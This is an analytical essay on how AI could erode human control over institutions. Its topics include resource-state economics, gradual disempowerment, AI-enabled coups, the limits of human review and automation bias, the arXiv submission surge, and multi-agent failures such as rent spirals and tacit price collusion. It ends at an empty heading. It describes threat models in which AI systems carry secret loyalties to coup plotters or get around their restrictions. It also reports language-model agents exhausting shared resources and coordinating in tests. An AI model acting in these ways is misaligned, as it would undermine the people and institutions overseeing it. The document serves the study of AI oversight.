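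In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. *The Intelligence Curse* treats a shift towards the revenue pattern of states that depend on natural resources as a warning sign. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

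Norway and the Congo depend on their natural resources to about the same degree, yet their people live very differently. Norway has invested its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per inhabitant. In the Congo, an estimated 73.5 per cent of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. One explanation is that Norway had good institutions before it had oil. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist who has advised the finance ministry, points out that the country had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with working courts, an active press and little corruption. He therefore finds it hard to say whether other countries could copy Norway. In a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not.

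Autocracies also differ in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 over the same period, while the president's small circle kept the oil money. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt.

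Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone in an autocracy with advanced AI. A ruler who made concessions under threat could withdraw them once the threat had passed, and AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolts hopeless. People's welfare can improve without their gaining political control, as it did in Oman, where people became much healthier but could not vote the sultan out. The same would be true of people who received a generous allowance that no parliament could change.

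*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, lists Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That claim is very hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Norway offers some hope that a democracy could outlast wage labour, but it hasn't tested the idea. Norwegians kept working, and about 70 per cent of the state's revenue still came from sources other than oil. The government still needed teachers, police officers and soldiers. It also had to prepare for the oil to run out, while a government funded by AI would face no such deadline. The experience of resource states makes it plausible that resource revenue weakens a government's reasons to invest in its people, and that strong institutions can offset this if they exist before the money arrives. It doesn't show what would happen to strong institutions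 if the government didn't need its people at all.

### Owning and voting without a wage

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, Tom Davidson accepts that people might stop earning wages but questions what follows from this. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn and keep money, governments could tax it at over 50 per cent and distribute the revenue to people. Davidson sees no reason why competition would force people to let AI systems own property, because a person can compete just as well by letting an AI invest on their behalf.

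People with money can also influence culture, even if AI produces most of it, because they choose what to watch and read. Davidson therefore expects economic power to stay with humans but become concentrated among a few of them. He guesses that all humans losing power while AI systems do what their developers intend is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

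Legal scholars have made a similar case for AI systems that do own property. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through registered companies, and considers the objection that such companies would come to control much of the economy. It answers that governments could tax the companies' assets and redistribute the proceeds, while people kept the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

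Both replies rely on the state to enforce property rights, collect the taxes and carry out what voters decide. Property depends on the state today as well, but most people who lost their savings could still earn a living. People who live on dividends or an allowance would not have that fallback if the state stopped protecting their income. A legal title to property or office also does not guarantee any say over it. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say in how the government spends the money. Yet English monarchs lost their powers largely through a civil war and a revolution, so their history is weak evidence that power can be lost unnoticed.

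It also matters whom a government's AI systems obey. If they serve the state as an institution, they may keep following its established procedures even when a president wants to change course, leaving him only to sign the results. If they serve the president personally, he keeps control but everyone else loses it. Davidson thinks the people in charge would foresee the first danger and adjust the systems. That seems plausible for a president with good advisers, but much less so for a junior minister who has inherited a housing agency.

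Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, make a broader case for existing institutions. They compare recent warnings about AI to Karl Marx's prediction that industrial capitalism would end in crisis. Marx correctly identified some harmful trends, including pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, but wages rose and political power spread. Goldstein and Salib credit markets and democratic government for this, noting that democratic government broke up the oil monopoly Standard Oil and built the welfare state. They expect such institutions to cope with AI too, but accept that the institutions may need radical changes, for example because someone could make unlimited copies of an AI voter.

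How much Marx's failure should reassure us depends on why he failed. If competition and elections were enough to prove him wrong, they may be enough again. But industrial workers could also stop production by striking, and governments needed them to fight wars. If this leverage won them the vote and the welfare state, and AI takes it away, which is a premise of the gradual disempowerment argument, the next transition will probably go worse.

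Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. Their feedback loops all make the problem worse, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that people organise and respond to what they think a technology means for them, so AI could provoke major social conflict long before it replaced everybody. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that people's ability to resist declines along with their usefulness. But it would not decline all at once. Mass unemployment is very easy to see, and it would affect millions of voters while many of their neighbours still had jobs and could strike. The objection is therefore strongest against the claim that losing work leads to losing control, and weaker against a loss of control that leaves employment and wages unchanged, because people would then have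 less reason to protest.

### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

Some jobs matter for control far out of proportion to their number. If a minister had ordered the old benefits agency to stop payments in districts that had voted against her party, she would have needed caseworkers, managers and lawyers to comply. Any of them could have refused, resigned or called a journalist.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 officials, each of whom has a 3 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all 100 comply is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. If 100 copies of one AI model replaced the officials, the copies' decisions would not be independent, and in the same situation they would probably all comply or all refuse.

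Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that replacing people in this way would make it easier to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed human supporters, but with sufficiently advanced AI, military and government leaders could replace their personnel with systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI project could also build systems with secret loyalties and supply them to others, such as an army. A small group could also keep the most powerful capabilities to itself. Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, considers leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters.

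People are an unreliable safeguard. Officials in the Robodebt scheme kept demanding payment of unlawful debts for more than four years, and soldiers have often fired on crowds. An AI model trained to refuse unlawful orders might refuse every time, in every copy, which would make it a better safeguard than those officials were. But whoever can retrain or replace the model can remove that safeguard, and could do so much faster than anyone could retrain a human army.

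After a coup of this sort, a few people would hold power, with AI as their tool. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales makes the same distinction between a group of humans who use AI to seize power and AI systems that gain power over humanity. Parliament and the voters would have lost control either way, but a successful coup is a case of capture because somebody could still direct the state.

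The coup argument also limits what we can learn from unemployment figures. Soldiers, security officers and senior civil servants are a small part of the workforce, so a government could replace most of them with AI with little effect on the unemployment rate. If Davidson and colleagues are right, replacing them could remove one of the main obstacles to dictatorship.

### Losing control while everyone still works

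People could also lose control of institutions without anybody losing a job. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one way this could happen in a future where very capable AI systems allocate public resources. Because these systems work so fast, human deliberation starts to look like a wasteful delay, and institutions cut back on it. People who deliberate less become worse at it, which makes delegating to AI look even more sensible. Eventually nobody can challenge the systems' decisions. The paper's scenario is hypothetical and it offers no measurements, so it shows only how such a decline could happen.

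The same could happen to the benefits agency even if it kept its whole staff on full pay. Suppose it moves the caseworkers to the telephones to explain the agents' decisions to claimants. Its employment figures would show nothing unusual. For a year or two, many of the caseworkers can still tell when a decision is wrong. Then the experienced ones retire, and their replacements have never decided a claim. When the minister asks whether the agents treat irregular earnings properly, her staff can read her the agents' own explanation, but they can't tell her whether it is right.

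People who work alongside AI could also help make decisions that they would not have made on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, examines situations in which an AI distorts a person's view of reality or leads them to value judgments that aren't authentically their own. It distinguishes this from deferring to an AI, which may be reasonable. If teams of people and AI drifted from human values in this way but outperformed people working alone, employers would still prefer the teams. A growing share of important work would then move away from what people value, even though people still had jobs doing it.

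Active loss of control doesn't depend on unemployment either. An agent can get around its restrictions in a fully staffed office, and interactions between several organisations' agents can cause failures even if nobody has lost a job. In all these cases, a policy that protected every job would leave the problem in place and might make it harder to notice.

### When weak institutions cannot redistribute

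Losing control can also make economic harm worse. Many proposals for dealing with unemployment assume that a government can find the income AI produces, tax it and pay it out. To do that, the government must be able to set goals, see what is happening and act on it.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a theoretical study of taxation, finds that governments could share the gains from AI so that every group of workers is better off. But if a monopolist supplies the AI, its profits at first grow too slowly to compensate the workers whom AI can replace, so the government also has to tax workers whose wages rise because AI makes them more productive. If it wants all workers to gain equally, it has to keep raising the tax rate as AI improves. A ministry that needs years to change a rule in its own software would struggle to do this.

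Companies can also weaken corporate income taxes by shifting profits and transferring intellectual property abroad, according to research cited in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026). *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country, such as the United Kingdom, that imports its AI and sends much of the profit to foreign owners. Norway's oil was easier to tax because companies could not move the oil fields.

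An example with invented figures shows how this could weaken a state. Suppose wages make up 60 units of an economy of 100, and the government taxes them at 30 per cent and the remaining 40 units, which are capital income, at 15 per cent. It collects 18 + 6 = 24 units. If wages fall to 20 units and capital income rises to 80, it collects 6 + 12 = 18. If half of the capital income then goes to foreign owners whom it can't tax, it collects only 6 + 6 = 12. Its revenue has halved just as many more people need its help, and the economy would have to double to make up the difference. Raising tax rates would help only if the government could make the companies pay.

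*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that democracies already fail to hold private economic power to account, that this is how modern democracy normally works, and that nobody should expect them to do better with AI. Norway's fund is a strong counterexample, and so are the progressive taxes of many other countries. But even a government that can tax companies still faces the danger if it acts too slowly.

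Losses of work and control could therefore worsen each other. Unemployment could reduce the revenue a state needs to supervise AI, and poor supervision could let more income escape tax. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* concludes that governments should pass their tax laws early, before they lose the incentive to care about citizens who no longer pay for them. An early law would help only if the tax office could still enforce it twenty years later, against companies whose accounts are prepared by AI agents and whose profits move several times a day.

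## Whether human review can keep up with AI systems that plan and decide

Tax offices and benefits agencies need people who can check what AI agents have done, though they don't have to check everything. If checking falls far enough behind, an institution can reach passive loss of control through a series of steps that each seemed sensible at the time.

### From delegation to dependence

At first the benefits agency gives its agents only the simplest claims, from tenants with one employer and a registered lease. A caseworker reads every draft decision before it goes out. The agents make few mistakes, and claimants who used to wait five weeks get an answer in two days. Managers therefore give the agents harder claims. After eighteen months the agents handle all four thousand claims that arrive each day. The number of people reading the agents' decisions hasn't grown with the volume, because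 the agency bought the system to save on salaries.

Meanwhile, most of the caseworkers leave. They knew things that weren't in any manual, for example that one large landlord always misdates its leases, or that school cleaners earn almost nothing in August. The agency also loses its means of training replacements, because new caseworkers used to learn on the simple claims that the AI agents now decide.

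The remaining staff approve decisions on a screen. Someone who has approved three hundred in a row without finding a mistake has good reason to expect the next one to be right. Approving takes one click, but overruling the agents means writing out reasons and missing the daily target.

Suppose the minister then wants people to do the work again. Her old caseworkers each settled two claims a day, so handling 4,000 claims a day would take 2,000 people. If 50 people who know the work remain, and each can train ten recruits in six months, the agency would need about two years to refill the office, while new claims kept arriving. Letting recruits train other recruits would be quicker but would probably cause more mistakes. If the ministry can't bear the disruption, the minister can't take back the work she delegated, and she has lost control of it.

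An agency can interrupt this sequence by keeping some caseworkers deciding claims by hand. A hundred of them would decide 200 claims a day, or 5 per cent, and would keep the skill needed to judge the agents. But their salaries would look like waste in any year when nothing went wrong. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition pushes organisations to use AI before they can control it. It compares this to the steam age, when industrialists claimed that rapid innovation made safety rules obsolete, and deadly boiler explosions remained frequent into the early 1900s. A benefits agency has no competitors, but its budget and backlog can create similar pressure. Claimants also can't go elsewhere, so the agency wouldn't face the market penalties that some writers expect for poorly controlled AI.

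### Longer tasks, harder checks

The tasks that agents can complete are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The half-hour figure that Bengio and colleagues gave in February was for tasks that agents complete reliably, which is a stricter standard.

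In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only about a one-in-five chance of passing 40. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, and by late 2027 agents would finish tasks that take a person ten weeks.

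The exact figures are uncertain. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra explains that the test suite contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long people would need for those instead of timing them. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks, but its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

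Equal proportional increases in time horizon don't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the early growth in time horizons took little improvement in AI, unlike the recent growth, which has been well beyond half an hour.

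Agents remain weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six leading models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

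These results give organisations a reason to keep people in charge of judgment, but they also make the reviewers' job look harder. Agents do best in work such as programming, where mistakes show up quickly, but organisations most need human reviewers in work where mistakes take longer to surface. A week of casework also contains hundreds of small choices about which document to trust or which question to drop. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may be unable to tell that the agent got one of those choices wrong.

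### What forty reviewers can catch

Suppose each of the agency's 4,000 daily claims involves about five decisions, such as whether to accept a lease or recover an overpayment. The agents then make 20,000 decisions a day. The agency's 40 reviewers spend six minutes on each decision they check, so each reviewer can check 70 in a seven-hour day. Together they check 2,800, or 14 per cent of the total.

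If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong, the agents make 200 errors a day. A random sample of 14 per cent of the decisions will contain about 28 of these errors. If reviewers recognise 80 per cent of the errors in the sample, they catch about 22, and the other 178 go out to claimants.

Now suppose the agency starts using agents to recheck every existing award each month, and the volume rises tenfold to 200,000 decisions a day. The error rate stays the same, so the agents make 2,000 errors. The reviewers still catch about 22, because

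errors caught = decisions reviewed × error rate × detection rate = 2,800 × 0.01 × 0.8 ≈ 22

and the total number of decisions does not appear in this formula. To go on reviewing 14 per cent, the agency would need 400 reviewers. To review everything, it would need almost 2,900, which is more than the number of caseworkers it started with.

This looks worse for the minister than it is, because review has two purposes. One is to put right individual mistakes before they hurt anyone, and here forty people plainly can't keep up. The other is to find out how well the system works, which depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the share of decisions it covers. A random sample of 2,800 will nearly always put an error rate of 1 per cent within about 0.4 percentage points of the truth, whether the agents make 20,000 decisions or 200,000. (Reviewers who miss a fifth of the errors will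 report a rate that is a fifth too low, but the agency can allow for this if it tests them with cases whose answers it knows.)

Many errors also share a cause. If the agents misread Parliament's rule on irregular earnings and so get one decision in 200 wrong, the reviewers will recognise about 11 such errors every day. Once someone sees the pattern, a single change to the software can correct all of them, including those that nobody reviewed. A rarer fault could last much longer. If it affects one decision in 100,000, the reviewers will recognise an example only about once every 45 working days. By then, at the higher volume, it will have affected about 90 people.

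A small team can keep a minister informed about a very large system as long as the team samples at random, most of the harm comes from common faults, and somebody can still change the software when the team finds one. But the team can't protect each claimant. The agency would have to rely on appeals for that, or find a better way to choose what its reviewers read.

### Letting a machine choose the cases

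The agency could use screening software that estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong and sends the most doubtful ones to the reviewers. Suppose the 2,800 decisions they read at the original volume then include 80 per cent of the errors. The reviewers would see 160 of the 200 errors instead of 28, and at the same detection rate they would catch 128.

| Decisions a day | Errors | How the agency chooses 2,800 to review | Errors among those | Errors caught |
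|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200 | At random | 28 | 22 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | At random | 28 | 22 |
| 20,000 | 200 | The tool's most doubtful 14 per cent | 160 | 128 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | A random tenth of the tool's most doubtful 14 per cent | 160 | 128 |

The same forty people catch almost six times as many errors, which suggests that human review can still work when people can't read everything. But the number of decisions they can read still limits them. At ten times the volume, the 14 per cent of decisions that the tool rated most doubtful would number 28,000, and the reviewers could read only a tenth of those. To show them 80 per cent of the errors again, the tool would have to select 2,800 decisions of which 1,600, more than half, were wrong. A tool that good could probably decide many of the claims itself.

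The calculation assumes that the tool can recognise errors the agents failed to avoid. This is plausible for missing documents and sums that don't add up. It is much less plausible where the tool and the agents run on the same model, or on models trained on similar data, because both may misread the same rule with equal confidence. The tool must also be trained on examples of errors, and if those come from appeals, it will be better at finding mistakes that people appeal against than other mistakes. Claimants and agents might also learn what it overlooks.

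To judge how well the tool works, the agency needs to know how many errors it misses as well as how many reviewers find among the cases it flags, so some reviewers must keep reading cases chosen at random. If the agency set aside 280 of its 2,800 daily reviews for this, it would catch about 117 errors a day instead of 128, but it would find out within weeks if the tool began to fail. A manager with a backlog might well see those 280 reviews as the least productive of the day.

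### Automation bias

The assumption that reviewers recognise 80 per cent of errors may be too optimistic. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, affects experts as well as beginners. In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in *Radiology* in 2023, 27 radiologists assessed breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 45 per cent.

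These percentages don't apply directly to benefit claims, where a reviewer can look up a rule or ring a landlord. But if detection fell from 80 to 45 per cent, the agency's random reviews would catch about 13 errors a day instead of 22. The radiologists' results also suggest that experience gives partial protection, which an agency loses when its long-serving caseworkers retire.

The design of the review task also affects how well people catch errors. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. An agency that tries to encourage care by making reviewers justify in writing each decision to overrule the agents may therefore get fewer objections.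 Participants' attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographic characteristics did, and people sceptical of AI found more of the errors.

Screening can counter automation bias by making errors more common among the cases people review. A reviewer who finds one error in every hundred cases soon stops expecting any, but with the screening tool, about one case in eighteen would contain an error. The agency could also plant false decisions among the real ones and tell reviewers afterwards which they had missed. Neither measure helps if the agency gives reviewers too little time to look at the evidence behind a decision.

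### Floods from outside

An institution that makes only modest use of AI can still face more work than its staff can review, because the people who write to it also use AI. Reviewers face the same shortage of time whether the volume comes from the agency's own AI agents or from claimants' software.

arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before journal review, relies on volunteers to check submissions. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris called the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

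Submissions therefore took eight years to double and then only two years to double again. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate of about 10 per cent a year, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, some 15,700 fewer than it did. These figures don't show how much of the excess AI caused. Boboris says only that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase. Submissions in arXiv's category for AI research grew more than sixfold over the same two years, and some of that growth must come from more people studying AI, whether or not they use AI to write.

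Other research comes closer to identifying the cause. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of arXiv papers and found that scientists who seemed to have adopted it then posted about a third more papers than comparable scientists who had not. Scientists may take up new tools when they already have a lot to publish, so this difference may overstate AI's effect. Even if AI led every scientist to post a third more papers, 24,700 would rise to only about 33,000. Better tools since that study or more people writing papers might explain the rest of the growth.

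Submissions kept rising despite the limit, and arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day grew by only about 1 per cent. The limit may have slowed the growth, though one month is too little to tell. It applies only to whoever submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out when arXiv announced it.

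Avasthi (2026) objects that human review capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month, regardless of how much science people are doing. This is a real drawback, because a repository that can't expand its review capacity and limits submissions instead will turn away good papers along with bad ones. A benefits agency would find it much harder to limit people to two claims a year, and a court can't ration access to justice this way without abandoning part of its purpose.

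Floods of this kind don't require advanced AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, asked the public about repealing its net neutrality rules and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Companies working for the broadband industry had submitted millions in the names of people who hadn't agreed to them, and one college student had used simple software to submit 7.7 million under invented names. The investigators established the cause by tracing the comments to the people who sent them. A count of comments, complaints or court filings doesn't show how they were produced, so a rise since 2022 is not by itself evidence that chatbots are responsible.

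Language models have made it easy to write a thousand letters that each raise a different point about a different clause, and an official may need to read them all. The official could discard a million identical letters at once, because in Ashby's terms they are a single disturbance that needs one response.

### Hartzog and Silbey's case against AI in institutions

So far the problem has been one of quantity, which more reviewers or better tools could ease. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey think AI does deeper damage. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. By an institution they mean the shared norms that guide a whole field, such as medicine, while a particular hospital is an organisation that puts those norms into practice. They argue that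 AI harms institutions when people use it as its makers intended.

Hartzog and Silbey start with expertise. They argue that when AI is good enough to replace human judgment, financial pressure leads organisations to replace people, and employees no longer pass on what they know to their successors. When AI is wrong, somebody has to take the time to find and repair the damage. They conclude that the institution is harmed in both cases. Their evidence that skills decline comes partly from a survey of office workers who reported making less mental effort when they used generative AI.

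Hartzog and Silbey also argue that AI takes human judgment out of decisions. In their example, an insurer's software decides which medical bills to pay, and a patient learns that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. The rule still exists, but the people applying it can't see it, question it or decide that it doesn't fit her case. Hartzog and Silbey think institutions depend on people who can object, such as Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a false alarm. They say an AI system has nothing at stake and no reason to challenge its superiors.

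Finally, they argue that AI isolates people. Colleagues who consult a flattering chatbot instead of each other get less practice at handling disagreement, and the institution loses the solidarity it needs to change. They cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some from a colleague, 42 per cent came to see that colleague as less trustworthy and 37 per cent as less intelligent.

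Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University's law school, replied that every claim of damage needs a baseline. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to work. Many people who need a lawyer can't afford one, so their alternative to imperfect help from AI is no help at all. An assistant that makes mistakes could still improve their chances. Perlman also asks his opponents to consider when AI might repair institutions that were already failing.

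Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, finds Perlman's question useful but somewhat beside the point. He thinks Hartzog and Silbey are right to treat institutions as social processes with roles and hierarchies, not just as producers of output. But he argues that AI is accelerating an existing decline, since people had stopped respecting those roles before it arrived. In 2020, for instance, *New York Times* reporters objected to the conduct of the opinion editor, who ran a separate department, and the publisher gave way.

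The benefits agency example lends some support to each side. As Hartzog and Silbey predict, the agency loses the caseworkers who could train successors and struggles to tell the minister whether a decision is right. But Robodebt did its damage with one crude formula that few of its many staff refused to apply. A claimant at the old agency who asked why she had been turned down might have waited weeks for a standard letter. If AI agents could give her their reasons within a minute, and a reviewer could check that those were the real ones, she could contest the rule more easily.

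Hartzog and Silbey's argument is also weaker where it depends on limits to what AI can do. They say that AI can only draw on the past and rarely produces original ideas, which fits poorly with systems that now complete week-long tasks. Their points about practice, dissent and reason-giving don't need this premise, and would if anything matter more if AI became so good that nobody saw a reason to question it. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the tension between the paper's sweeping diagnosis and its modest remedies, and the case for tools designed for a particular institution. If such tools can work well, the damage depends on how AI is designed and managed, and is not inevitable.

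### Breast screening in Sweden

Swedish hospitals tested one such AI tool in a randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is usual. In the other, the software gave each X-ray a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

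Screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for the ordinary procedure, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12 per cent less common, although this could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44 per cent fewer X-rays to read. The hospitals gained review capacity and used it more effectively, much as the benefits agency does with its screening tool.

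This is strong evidence against the claim that AI degrades institutions whenever people use it as intended. But the hospitals had advantages that the agency lacks. A person still looked at every X-ray. Missed cancers are usually discovered eventually, so the hospitals could count the ones the new procedure had missed, whereas many people who are wrongly refused housing support never come back. X-rays also don't change in response to the software, as an applicant's behavior might.

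The trial also did not test whether radiologists who use AI for years can still read X-rays well without it. A study of colonoscopies gives some reason to worry. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined procedures at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the fall. If the doctors' skill did decline, it declined within months, among experienced specialists who were still doing the work every day, and the benefits agency's reviewers would get far less practice.

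## What happens when AI agents negotiate with one another

Once landlords and claimants also use AI agents, many of the benefits agency's outcomes depend on several agents. An outcome can then be bad even though no single agent has made a mistake that a reviewer could find.

Suppose the ministry tells the agency's agents to accept any rent up to 3 per cent above the local average for the previous quarter, since some homes are better than average. Landlords tell their agents to get the best rent they can. The landlords' agents soon find that the agency never refuses a rent at its limit, so they all ask for that. The average rises by 3 per cent, the limit rises with it, and after eight quarters rents are 27 per cent higher. Every agent has followed its instructions, but neither the ministry, which wanted to limit rents, nor any landlord decided on that increase.

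Human letting agents could cause the same spiral, though probably more slowly, because they can't test the limit on hundreds of tenancies in a week.

Language models have caused similar damage in simulations. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which several models share a resource, such as a fishery, that renews itself unless they take too much. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy. In an announcement by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, Tiberio Caetano, one of Reid's co-authors, had warned that "a collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents". *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that coordinated during tests at OpenAI.

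### Who can step in

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute sort groups of agents into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when the agency's document-checking agent passes files to its deciding agent. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, as they would if the ministry ran a portal whose terms landlords' agents had to follow. In open environments, no one governs the whole group, as when the agency's agent deals with whatever software a claimant has installed.

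An organisation that governs all its agents can still suffer group failures. It might ask one agent to check another, but the two may miss the same errors. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. But the organisation has many remedies. It can use different models, make agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text, restore an earlier state of the system, or switch everything off.

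Under shared rules, an organisation can control only its own agents. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then halves the limit during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to pay more than $10,000. Inside one company a manager could cancel the order, but here the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could have prevented this by making both sides confirm the terms or by allowing a cooling-off period. Its operator can also watch for patterns across the marketplace that no single participant can see.

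An open environment has no such operator. The agency can refuse to deal with unknown agents or limit what its own agents may agree to, but it may not know who controls the agents it deals with. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. So a hundred good references for a landlord's agent might all come from other agents the landlord controls.

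| What the agency might need to do | One organisation governs all agents | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agents' instructions | All of them | Its own, and others' only through the rules | Its own |
| Stop every agent involved | Yes | Only through the operator | No |
| Find out what happened | From its own logs | If participants share their logs | Only from its own side |
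| Undo an agreement | Usually | Through a cooling-off period or dispute process | If the other party consents or a court orders it |

A ministry can partly choose its tier. If it requires landlords to use its portal, it can suspend their agents. But it can end up in an open environment without meaning to, because a claimant's agent can fill in a web form that the ministry designed for people.

### High prices without an agreement

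Pricing is the best-studied case of agents coordinating without an agreement. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a period while both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 that period. The other then cuts its price too, and each earns 6 in every later period.

Whether undercutting pays depends on how much a seller values future profit. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1, so that a profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ now. Keeping the price high is worth

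10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

The high price holds if 10/(1 − δ) is at least as large as 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so

δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9.

With a discount factor of 0.9, for instance, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting only 69. The sellers can keep the price high without speaking to each other, as long as each expects the other to respond to a price cut. Economists call this tacit collusion.

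Software makes the condition easier to meet by shortening the periods. If sellers change prices daily and value a profit a year from now 10 per cent less than one today, the discount factor from one day to the next is about 0.9997. If one seller undercuts another, the rival can respond the next morning, before the undercutter has gained much.

But the calculation shows only that high prices can last. Two sellers that each earn 6 from the start, and expect the other to keep its price low, also have no reason to change. Researchers run experiments because they can't tell from theory alone which outcome a given pair of pricing agents will reach.

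### Experiments with pricing agents

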